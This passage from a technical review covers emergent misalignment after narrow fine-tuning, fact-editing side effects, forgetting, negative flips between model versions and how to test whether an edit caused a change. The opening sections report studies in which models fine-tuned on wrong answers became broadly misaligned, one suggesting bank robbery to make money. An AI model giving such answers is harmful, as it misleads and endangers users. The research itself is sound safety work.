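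Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and tested how general it was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers, with three seeds, and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. One model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

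When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues, in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

Correct data can also do harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

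The size of the effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. Their measure is 0 if fine-tuning changes nothing and 1 if the fine-tuned model misbehaves every time. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It was near zero for models trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of general skills. Qwen3.8's low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per combination, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs.

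Whether testers find a side effect also depends on which questions they use. The models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight questions from the original study, but they became more discriminatory on the larger test (a shift of 0.18). An engineer who relied on the eight questions would have concluded that the edit had no side effects. These results don't contradict the original one, because GPT-4o was not among the eight models tested.

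### Competing explanations of the broad effects

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by personas, which are characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Playing a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning can lower the loss by strengthening that character, which also affects answers on other topics. To test this, they looked in GPT-4o for features (here, directions in the model's internal activity) that became more active after fine-tuning. One was associated with toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the effect in these models.

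Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a general evil persona causes emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 prompts were from the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only prompted to act maliciously did not show this pattern. Training data with the same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when it was written as code than when it was written as advice.

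Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, so the correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Both results show that the spread isn't random, but neither is enough to predict reliably how the model will answer a particular question.

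Li and colleagues also have stronger evidence against a single mechanism. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed models in similar internal directions, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. The persona explanation could still be right for some data sets, but a correction that works for one edit may worsen the effects of another.

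Preventing or undoing the spread is also harder than it first seemed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected internal features during fine-tuning, which reduced misalignment, but the misalignment could return through other features with longer training. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery when they trained a model on sound financial advice after bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the two sets of answers were matched in length. The model had apparently responded in part to the length of the answers.

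### Which examples a model forgets

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. Jin and Ren (2024) looked for patterns in this forgetting in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models on each of 85 tasks separately and measured how much the loss rose on each of about 140,000 documents from the original training data. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

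If every task damaged the same documents, the forgetting of document $j$ after task $i$ would be $\alpha_i\beta_j$, where $\alpha_i$ is how destructive the task is and $\beta_j$ is how fragile the document is. This model explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Adding two more such products, to account for documents that are forgotten only after certain tasks, raised the share to at least 69%. Forgetting was even more regular in the older Pythia and MPT models, with over 88% of the variation explained, but the figure was only about 65% for the newer OLMo2 models.

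The similarity between a task and a document, in wording or in the model's internal representation, had almost no correlation with forgetting. The product of their gradients, which the formula for a single step suggests as a predictor, had a correlation of just 0.06. Knowing what an edit was about therefore didn't help much in predicting which documents it would damage.

Past edits were a better guide to what a model would forget. Jin and Ren measured how much a model forgot of 30 documents after a new task, then estimated the forgetting of the others from the patterns of earlier tasks, much as an online shop predicts what a customer will like from the tastes of similar customers. In a test of which previously correct answers a model would lose, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 58 out of 100, compared with 6 for random guessing. Mixing the documents most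 at risk back into the training data reduced forgetting more than mixing in random ones. But the method needs a model that has at least begun training on the new task, so it can't predict the damage from the planned edit alone.

### Editing a single fact

Some methods try to change one fact in a language model, such as who holds an office, without retraining it on a large data set. *SCAN* (2026) lists the usual criteria for success. The model should give the new answer to the original question (reliability) and to rephrased versions of it (generality), but its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same (locality). Generality and locality are hard to achieve together for the reason given at the start of this section.

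Suppose a layer of a network multiplies a vector that represents the question by a matrix, and the result determines the answer. With two-dimensional vectors, engineers can change the results for questions represented by (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately, because each uses its own column of the matrix. But the result for a third question represented by (1, 1) is always the sum of the other two, so engineers can't change it without changing at least one of them. In general, once the vectors of the other questions span all the dimensions, no edit to the matrix can change the result for one question alone.

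*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a similar limit for editing language models, assuming that they store more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. In real networks, a small change in a result often leaves the final answer the same, but these changes can add up. According to earlier studies summarised in *KLOD* (2026), models that receive many edits in a row may forget earlier edits and get worse at reasoning and answering questions.

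An edit's measured side effects depend heavily on where the method stores the new fact. *MedKIT* (2026) compared several methods on medical knowledge. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change the model's existing parameters, substantially disturbed related facts and weakened general abilities. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE, which add new components to hold the edits, left related facts largely intact, though WISE still reduced general abilities by about 10%. Methods that supply the new information with the question, without changing the parameters, had a negligible effect on general abilities.

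An edit can also change too few answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT tend to suppress the old fact instead of replacing it. The edits didn't carry over to related knowledge, and switching off a small part of the network restored the original answers, even for facts that weren't used to identify that part.

*EngramEdit* (2026) comes closest to a lookup table. It stores edits in a memory whose entries the model retrieves when particular short word sequences appear in the text. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score fell more on one task than on the others. An older method that also changed only selected memory entries preserved general abilities about as well, but its edits carried over much less to rephrased questions. Even in EngramEdit's memory, many texts share the common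 word sequences, so the method penalises large changes to the entries that the model uses most often.

Most tests of locality check a list of facts chosen in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that these tests can't detect damage to facts that nobody thought were connected to the edit.

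## Which answers change between model versions

An update can change answers that nobody thought to check, but engineers can count the changes on any labelled test set by running the old and new versions on it. Comparing only the two accuracies can miss these changes, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

### Churn and flips

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different answers. An input is a positive flip if only the new version gets it right, and a negative flip if only the old version does. With two classes, every changed answer is one or the other. With more classes, the new version can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to churn without changing accuracy.

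Suppose the engineers raise the message filter's threshold from 2 to 2.5. Of 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the new version lets through 1,637 harmless messages that the old one flagged (positive flips) and 150 harmful messages that the old one caught (negative flips). Accuracy rises from 97.6% to 99.1%, even though more harmful messages reach people.

Let the positive flip rate (PFR) and the negative flip rate (NFR) be shares of all inputs. The old version's accuracy is the share of inputs that both versions get right plus the NFR. The new version's accuracy is that same share plus the PFR. Subtracting one from the other gives

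$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}.$$

The accuracy gain therefore determines only the difference between the two rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct answer and fixes another 1%, so 1% of answers change. At worst, it corrects all of the old version's errors (10% of inputs) and makes all of its own errors (9%) on inputs the old version got right, so 19% of answers change between right and wrong. If the two versions' errors were independent, 17.2% would change, with 9.1% positive and 8.1% negative flips.

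Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the number of negative flips by the number of all test inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs that the old version got right, which always gives a figure at least as high. They compared the language models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 questions. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong, so the negative flip rate is 12.2% by the first method and 29.3% by the second. This section uses the first method unless otherwise noted.

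### Early measurements in vision and language

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet's photographs. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, did the same for two language tasks in which the answer is a whole structure. One task was to work out the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence, and the other was to turn a request to a virtual assistant into a form that a program can execute. An answer counts as correct here only if the entire structure is right. The positive flips in the table follow from the other two columns:

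| Update | Accuracy gain (points) | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: same network trained again | −0.1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet: larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | +4.4 | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet: different, larger network (ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161) | +7.4 | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet: twice as many training images | +4.9 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Grammar: different type of parser | +2.0 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
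| Assistant requests: larger pretrained model | +1.3 | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Assistant requests: a quarter more training data | +0.6 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

In most of these updates, negative flips were at least about as numerous as the net gain in correct answers. Even replacing the early network AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused about 3% negative flips. About a quarter of the larger assistant model's errors were on requests that its predecessor had handled correctly.

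Retraining alone causes some of these flips, since runs that differ only in their random seed also disagree. But two versions share many of their errors. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same network, the negative flip rate was 30% of what it would have been if the errors were independent. They call this ratio the relative negative flip rate and use it to compare tasks with different error rates.

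### Updates of language models

In an August 2026 study, Sheng and Lu compare six pairs of successive open language models that people downloaded and used: Qwen2 and 2.5, Qwen2.5 and 3, Llama-3 and 3.1, Mistral v0.2 and v0.3, Gemma 1.1 and 2, and Llama-2 and 3. They treat the last pair separately because Llama-3 is much stronger than Llama-2. All models answered with greedy decoding, which adds the most probable piece of text at every step, so the same model gives the same answer each time.

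The six benchmarks were two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the lowest and highest values for the five pairs other than the Llama-2 and Llama-3 pair. Its flip rates are shares of the answers that the old version got right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy gain (points) | Negative flip rate |
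|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3,000 | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA | 448 | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH | 5,000 | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval | 164 | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP | 500 | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only 2.1 points. 365 answers went from right to wrong (negative flips), so about 428 must have gone from wrong to right. Together, these make up more than a quarter of all the answers.

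Some of these flips are less serious than they look. On GPQA, where each question has four options, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky. If the new version guesses again on those questions, it will get about three quarters of them wrong without having lost any knowledge. A single greedy answer can also change because two options had nearly equal probabilities. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli (2026), who argues for asking each model the same question repeatedly, which gives more reliable results but takes more compute.

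### Predicting which answers will flip

If engineers could tell in advance which answers had probably become wrong, they could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify such answers without retraining either model. The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, which for a multiple-choice question is the highest probability it gives to any option. Other signals compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

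Each signal is judged by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random negative flip gets a higher risk score than a random answer that did not flip. Chance level is 0.5. A signal could have a high AUROC only because it carries the same information as the new model's confidence. Sheng and Lu therefore fitted one predictor that used only confidence and another that used both confidence and the signal. They fitted both on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set. The signal's added value is the increase in AUROC from the first predictor to the second.

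On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone did well, and signals such as attention patterns or the old model's uncertainty rarely improved on it. On MATH, likelihood drift helped in three of the five updates, and for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 it raised the AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.76. It helped most often on programming tasks, where one wrong line can make a fluent, high-confidence program fail, but it lowered the AUROC by 0.11 for the Mistral models on HumanEval. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several comparison signals rarely did better than the best one alone.

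These results cover only questions that the old model got right, and in practice nobody knows which those are. Without that information, the AUROC of new-model confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The counts for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 explain most of the drop. Low confidence mainly indicates that the new model's answer is wrong, and a wrong answer is a negative flip only if the old model was right. Qwen3 got about 1,690 of the 3,000 questions wrong, but only 365 of those were negative flips. Qwen2.5 also got the rest wrong, so a low-confidence answer is usually wrong in both versions.

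Comparing the two models' answers has a similar weakness. A changed answer is a negative flip if the old answer was right, but without the label we can't tell whether it was, and the change may be an improvement.

The old model's confidence partly predicts which of its correct answers will become wrong after an update. On MMLU-Pro, the model's uncertainty predicted these negative flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.64, so uncertainty was a poor guide to which programs would break. Yan and colleagues had already found that photographs whose answers flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but that uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the others.

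Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest training several equally good models before release and noting where they disagree. In their experiments, such models often disagreed on most of the inputs whose answers changed after an update with new data. These disagreements can give engineers a rough idea of how many answers will change, but many of the answers the models disagree on may never change.

### Sending risky requests back to the old model

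Sheng and Lu also tried to repair flips. They ranked all requests by risk and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model. The table shows the share of negative flips that this caught in three cases, and the net effect on accuracy when a comparison signal did the ranking:

| Update and benchmark | Caught by new-model confidence | Caught by a comparison signal | Net accuracy with the comparison signal (points) |
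|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Sending 10% of requests at random would catch about 10% of the flips, so most of these rankings contain useful information. But accuracy hardly improved, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. In the Gemma trial, the fallback repaired 5 of 17 negative flips, and the gain of 1.8 points was about three of the 164 programs. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing a signal in advance would probably do worse.

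Each update caused only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval, which limits all the programming results. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the newest dates from April 2025, and none reasoned at length before answering. Sheng and Lu used open models because many of their signals require access to a model's internal computations. Counting flips requires only the answers, so engineers can make the same comparison for larger commercial models as long as the old version is still available.

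### Ensembles

Averaging several networks reduces negative flips between versions as well as disagreement between training runs. When Yan and colleagues replaced each single network with an average of 16, negative flips on ImageNet fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. The error rate also fell, from about 30% to 26%, but that explains only part of the improvement, because the relative negative flip rate dropped from 30% to 9%.

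The method requires 16 times as much training, and all 16 networks must process every input. The old version must be an ensemble too, so the method can't help a company that already uses a single network. When the number of classes grew from 500 to 1,000, using groups of four networks reduced negative flips on the original classes only from 8.1% to 6.7%.

### Distillation towards the old model

Distillation trains the new version to match the correct labels and, at the same time, the old version's outputs. A simple version would also teach the new model its predecessor's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation therefore puts more weight on examples that the old model got right. For each training example $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

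$$loss(f_{\text{new}}(x), y) + w(x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $s_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{old}}(x)$ are the lists of scores that the two models give to the classes. The weight $w(x)$ is 6 if the old model is right about $x$ and 1 if it is wrong. When they retrained the same network, this reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, compared with 3.9% when every example had a weight of 1. Giving the wrong examples no weight at all worked less well (5.3%). So did raising the weight on the right ones to 21, which increased both negative flips and errors.

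Only one network runs in use, so answering takes no more computation than before. But distillation increases errors. Yan and colleagues call the increase slight, which is true when the architecture and data stay the same (the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%). In a test that combined a larger network with more training data, distillation reduced negative flips by 1.2 points, from 3.6% to 2.4%, but raised the error rate by 4.1 points, from 23.8% to 27.9%.

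According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues required the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. They then relaxed this constraint into a distillation term, which discourages flips but does not guarantee that the rate stays within the limit.

The benefit of distillation depends on the task. Distillation hardly reduced flips for Cai and colleagues' grammar parsers. The researchers suspect that the old parser was almost always right on its training sentences, so its answers added little information to the labels.

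### Preserving margins when classes are added

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Adding a class can reduce the margin or make it negative. If a photograph of a wolf scores 4 for "wolf" and 3 for "dog", adding a "coyote" class that scores 4.2 changes the answer from "wolf" to "coyote".

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, try to keep the old margins by adding a bias to the scores during training. In a simplified version, training might add 1 to every new class's score, so an old class ranks first only if its score is more than 1 higher than theirs were before the addition. When the bias is removed after training, some of that lead remains as a margin. But the bias also lets new classes rank first during training with scores that would be too low without it, and a large bias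 can make the model noticeably less accurate on those classes. Ricci and colleagues therefore distil from two models, the old version and a separate new one trained without the bias.

The method reduced negative flips on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with competitive accuracy. The preprint, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), reports two drawbacks. Engineers have to train an extra model on all the classes and find a suitable bias for each task by trial and error. The extra training takes less computation than most ensembles.

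### Choosing between old and new outputs

Engineers can also keep both versions and choose which answer to use for each input. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) tests several rules for doing this. The simplest uses the new answer only if the new model is more confident than the old one. Compared with always using the new answer, this can't add negative flips, because an input that keeps its old answer doesn't flip. If both models are perfectly calibrated, it can't lower accuracy either, since it always picks the answer more likely to be right.

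A stricter rule also requires the new model to have been more confident on average over the course of its training. A third method feeds both models' outputs into a small network, trained with a distillation term. The table shows negative flip rates after the engineers' usual kind of update, retraining with additional data:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | FairFace (photographs of faces) | IMDB (film reviews) |
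|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6.45% | 12.45% | 6.38% |
| Distillation | 4.35% | 7.24% | 4.95% |
| Ensembles | 2.18% | 5.51% | 3.24% |
| Higher confidence | 2.53% | 5.78% | 2.45% |
| Higher confidence now and during training | 2.02% | 5.08% | 2.15% |
| Small network with distillation | 0.63% | 2.64% | 2.02% |

Adam and colleagues listed a result only if accuracy was as high as without treatment. This requirement matters because always returning the old answer would eliminate negative flips, but it would also eliminate the benefit of the update. The small network did not meet the requirement on CIFAR-100.

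The main drawback is having to run two models for every input. The confidence rule also fails when the new model is wrong but more confident than the old one, for example when the old model is right with 80% confidence and the new one is wrong with 90%. Better calibration didn't help on CIFAR-10, where negative flips stayed at 2.2%, because both models had been overconfident in much the same way and correcting this rarely changed which was more confident. The tests covered a single update, and it's unclear how well the rules would work over many.

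For structured answers, Cai and colleagues had the new model generate ten candidates and used the old model to choose one. In the update to a larger assistant model, this cut negative flips from 3.2% to 0.7% and slightly improved accuracy. Here too, engineers have to keep both models, and the new one has to produce ten answers instead of one.

In 2024, Schumann and colleagues proposed interpolating between the old and new parameters, which avoids running two models. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions this work but examines a case where no such training remedy applies. It measures the flips that occur when engineers replace a system's search component with one that somebody else trained.

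### Whether negative flips can be removed entirely

Yan and colleagues point out that keeping the old model produces no negative flips. A new model that made no mistakes would also produce none. The interesting case is an update that improves accuracy but still leaves errors. Engineers could avoid negative flips on a fixed list of labelled inputs by storing every correct old answer in a lookup table, but this wouldn't prevent them on other inputs.

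Adam and colleagues write that it is infeasible to eliminate negative flips when training a single model, even on small data sets. Their evidence concerns flips between epochs of one training run, not between released versions. They trained a network on 1,000 pictures of house numbers and corrected each step so that its direction would not raise the loss on any picture. This prevented many flips, but some still occurred, partly because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42 while another class rises from 0.35 to 0.50, the loss falls but the answer becomes wrong. Adam and colleagues say only that some of these flips "may be inevitable". The flips were temporary, since the network classified all 1,000 pictures correctly by the end of training.

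Yan and colleagues were more optimistic. Negative flips kept falling as they enlarged their ensembles, even after accuracy had levelled off, and they suggested that an update might reach zero flips without reaching zero errors. Adam and colleagues' results on FairFace make this less likely for ordinary updates, since ensembles of 9 networks had 5.1% negative flips and ensembles of 17 still had 5.0%. The results may differ because of the training data. Large ensembles trained on the same examples with the same settings should converge on the same answers, but adding data changes those answers.

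Where classes overlap, changing a filter's answer makes some negative flips unavoidable. Suppose 100 messages read "I will find you" and 30 of them are threats. If the old filter flags them all and the new one lets them all through, the update produces 70 positive flips and 30 negative ones. No training method can produce the 70 without the 30 if the filter sees only the text. In general, changing the answer to an input $x$ causes a negative flip with a probability of at least $\min(p(x), 1-p(x))$. A new feature, such as the surrounding conversation, can remove this limit if it shows which messages are threats.

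## Testing whether an edit caused a change in behaviour

Comparing two versions of the filter shows which answers flipped, but not whether the edit caused the flips, because changing only the random seed would also have flipped some answers.

### One training run is one draw

Suppose 60% of training runs on the old data would produce a filter that correctly lets the message about the seat through, and 70% would after the engineers add their 500 messages. The edit raises the chance of a correct result on this message by 10 percentage points, but the engineers have only one old filter and one new one to compare. There is a 28% chance (0.4 × 0.7) that only the new filter is right, an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that only the old one is right, and a 54% chance that both give the same answer. This helpful edit would therefore appear to do nothing about half the time and to do harm almost a fifth of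 the time. If the edit had no effect and both figures were 60%, the two filters would still disagree 48% of the time.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the training data. The effect of an edit is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. These distributions can differ even if their averages don't. In one of the paper's small examples, removing a certain training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run, which matters to anyone who will train and release a single model.

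### How many runs a test needs

To test for a change in the average, engineers can train $n$ models with the edit and $n$ without it. They usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$ (the power). If the results have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, they need

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

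where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

In one of Jordan's set-ups, the accuracy of fully trained networks on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points then takes about 40 runs with the edit and 40 without. Detecting a gain of 0.05 points takes four times as many. With only one run of each, a network whose edit raises average accuracy by 0.1 points would still score lower than the unedited one about a third of the time.

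Single answers need far more runs. To detect that the chance of a correct answer rose from 60% to 70%, engineers need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\cdot 0.4 + 0.7\cdot 0.3)}{0.1^2} \approx 350$$

runs with the edit and as many without it. This holds for one message chosen in advance. If the engineers checked 10,000 messages in this way, about 500 would seem to have changed even if the edit did nothing. Keeping the chance of even one such false alarm below 5% would take about 1,300 runs of each kind.

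### What shared seeds, larger test sets and smaller models save

Engineers can train each pair of models, one with the edit and one without, from the same seed. If the seed shifts both results in the same direction, part of its effect cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. If results vary equally with and without the edit, and paired results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 40 runs to 4.

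Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy, where a program learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income. In one comparison, the basic income reduced wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. When Sharma ignored the pairing, the same 44 runs gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so the direction of the effect was uncertain.

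Neural classifiers seem to benefit much less from pairing runs by seed. After long training, even a tiny change to one starting parameter has nearly the same effect as a new seed, and an edit to the data disturbs training at least as much. For single answers, Jordan's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.01 between these long runs when they share a seed. In short training runs, the correlation was roughly 0.12 to 0.18. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends pairing, but it also pairs the random split into training and test data. Pairing the split may still help, since a difficult test set is difficult for both models. If the correlation were negative, pairing would increase the number of runs needed.

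A larger test set helps more with average accuracy, because most of the variation between Jordan's fully trained networks came from the limited number of test images. With 100,000 test images instead of 10,000, about 6 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the 0.1-point gain, and with unlimited images about 2 would be enough. With so few runs, engineers have to know the standard deviation beforehand. This reduction in runs depends on all runs being nearly equally good, which was not true of BERT-Large, and the new images have to come from the same distribution. More test images also provide no further information about the message with the seat.

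Engineers can also test the edit on a small proxy model. If a proxy run uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, 700 proxy runs use less compute than one full run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that such a controlled experiment measures a causal effect at the small scale, but that only experiments at a larger scale can show whether the effect holds there. It cites one case where proxies accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model, and another where proxies used for choosing training data stopped being valid once other training settings changed.

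The proxy's settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models ranked different training data sets. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates (step sizes) and above 0.92 when they used much smaller ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also argues that data influences models consistently across scale. But small models can predict how data sets rank by average performance much more easily than they can predict a large model's answer to one message, which a small model may get wrong for reasons that don't affect the large one.

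### Comparing two finished models

When repeating the training is too expensive, engineers can at least check whether two finished models really differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the flips. If both models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin.

One edit stored some of a Llama model's intermediate results with fewer bits. Accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points, and 9.03% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If flips in either direction were equally likely, an excess of negative flips at least this large would occur only about twice in 100,000 trials. Treating the two accuracies as independent would more than double the standard error of the difference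 and make the drop look inconclusive. The number of flips alone doesn't show whether accuracy fell, since another compressed version had 8.71% flips and no loss of accuracy. Repeating the test with the same model and settings also flipped 1.3% of answers, because of rounding.

Compression involves no new training run, so a real difference between the original and compressed models is the effect of the edit. After retraining, the same test can show only that the two models differ, because the difference might come from the random seed instead of the edit.

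Language models usually sample their answers, so a single answer to a question may also be unrepresentative. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. For each question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of right answers by the typical measurement error. Clinical psychologists use this ratio, the Reliable Change Index, to judge whether a patient has really improved. They count a change as reliable if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

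From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Qwen3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and half of these changes were at least as large as the difference between 0 and 9 right answers out of 10. For the Llama models, Cacioli also compared single greedy answers. This comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it showed were not reliable. Those 83 are 25% of the apparent changes and only about 5% of the unchanged questions, although the abstract describes them as 25% of the unchanged questions.

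The large changes are convincing, but the counts of reliable changes are probably too high. Cacioli used the same measurement error for every question in a comparison, although many questions always got the same result and so had no error. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the method would report a reliable change about half the time. A check that shuffled the version labels doesn't resolve this, because it seems to test only whether improvements outnumber deteriorations. Its limit of 299 for Qwen is about what would result from deciding the direction of each of the 560 changes by coin toss. Cacioli acknowledges that a statistical model with a separate error for each question would suit the data better.

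### When several edits act together

A new version usually contains more than one edit. Suppose a classifier flags messages that score above 1.5, a message scores 0, and edits A and B each add 1 to its score. The new version, with both edits, flags the message. An engineer who adds each edit separately to the old version will find that neither changes the answer. If the engineer instead removes each edit separately from the new version, each will appear responsible for the whole change. Both results are correct, so there is no single answer to which edit caused the change.

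Removing one edit at a time is called a removal test, or ablation. It has the opposite weakness when either edit alone would be enough. If A and B each add 2, removing either one still leaves the message flagged, so neither edit appears to matter.

To find every such combination, engineers have to test all subsets of the edits. There are $2^k$ subsets of $k$ edits, so ten edits require 1,024 versions and, at 40 runs each, 40,960 training runs. Removing the ten edits one at a time takes only 11 versions and 440 runs, but it can't detect when two or more edits would each cause the change on their own.

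A factorial design uses runs more efficiently. Each run gets a different combination of edits, chosen so that every edit is present in half of the runs and evenly mixed with the others. With 80 runs, the engineers compare the 40 that include A with the 40 that don't, then divide the same 80 runs by B, and so on for all ten edits. This gives each edit's average effect over many combinations of the others, which is useful if the edits mostly act independently. In the example where A works only together with B, A's average effect is half a flip, although its effect in any actual version is either a whole flip or none. The engineers would need about 320 runs to detect that A's effect on accuracy is 0.1 points larger with B than without B, four times as many as they would need to detect an average effect of 0.1 points.

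Sometimes people still want to divide the responsibility between the edits. Shapley shares, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, do this by imagining that the edits are added one after another. The share of an edit is the change that occurs when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. For a set $K$ of $k$ edits,

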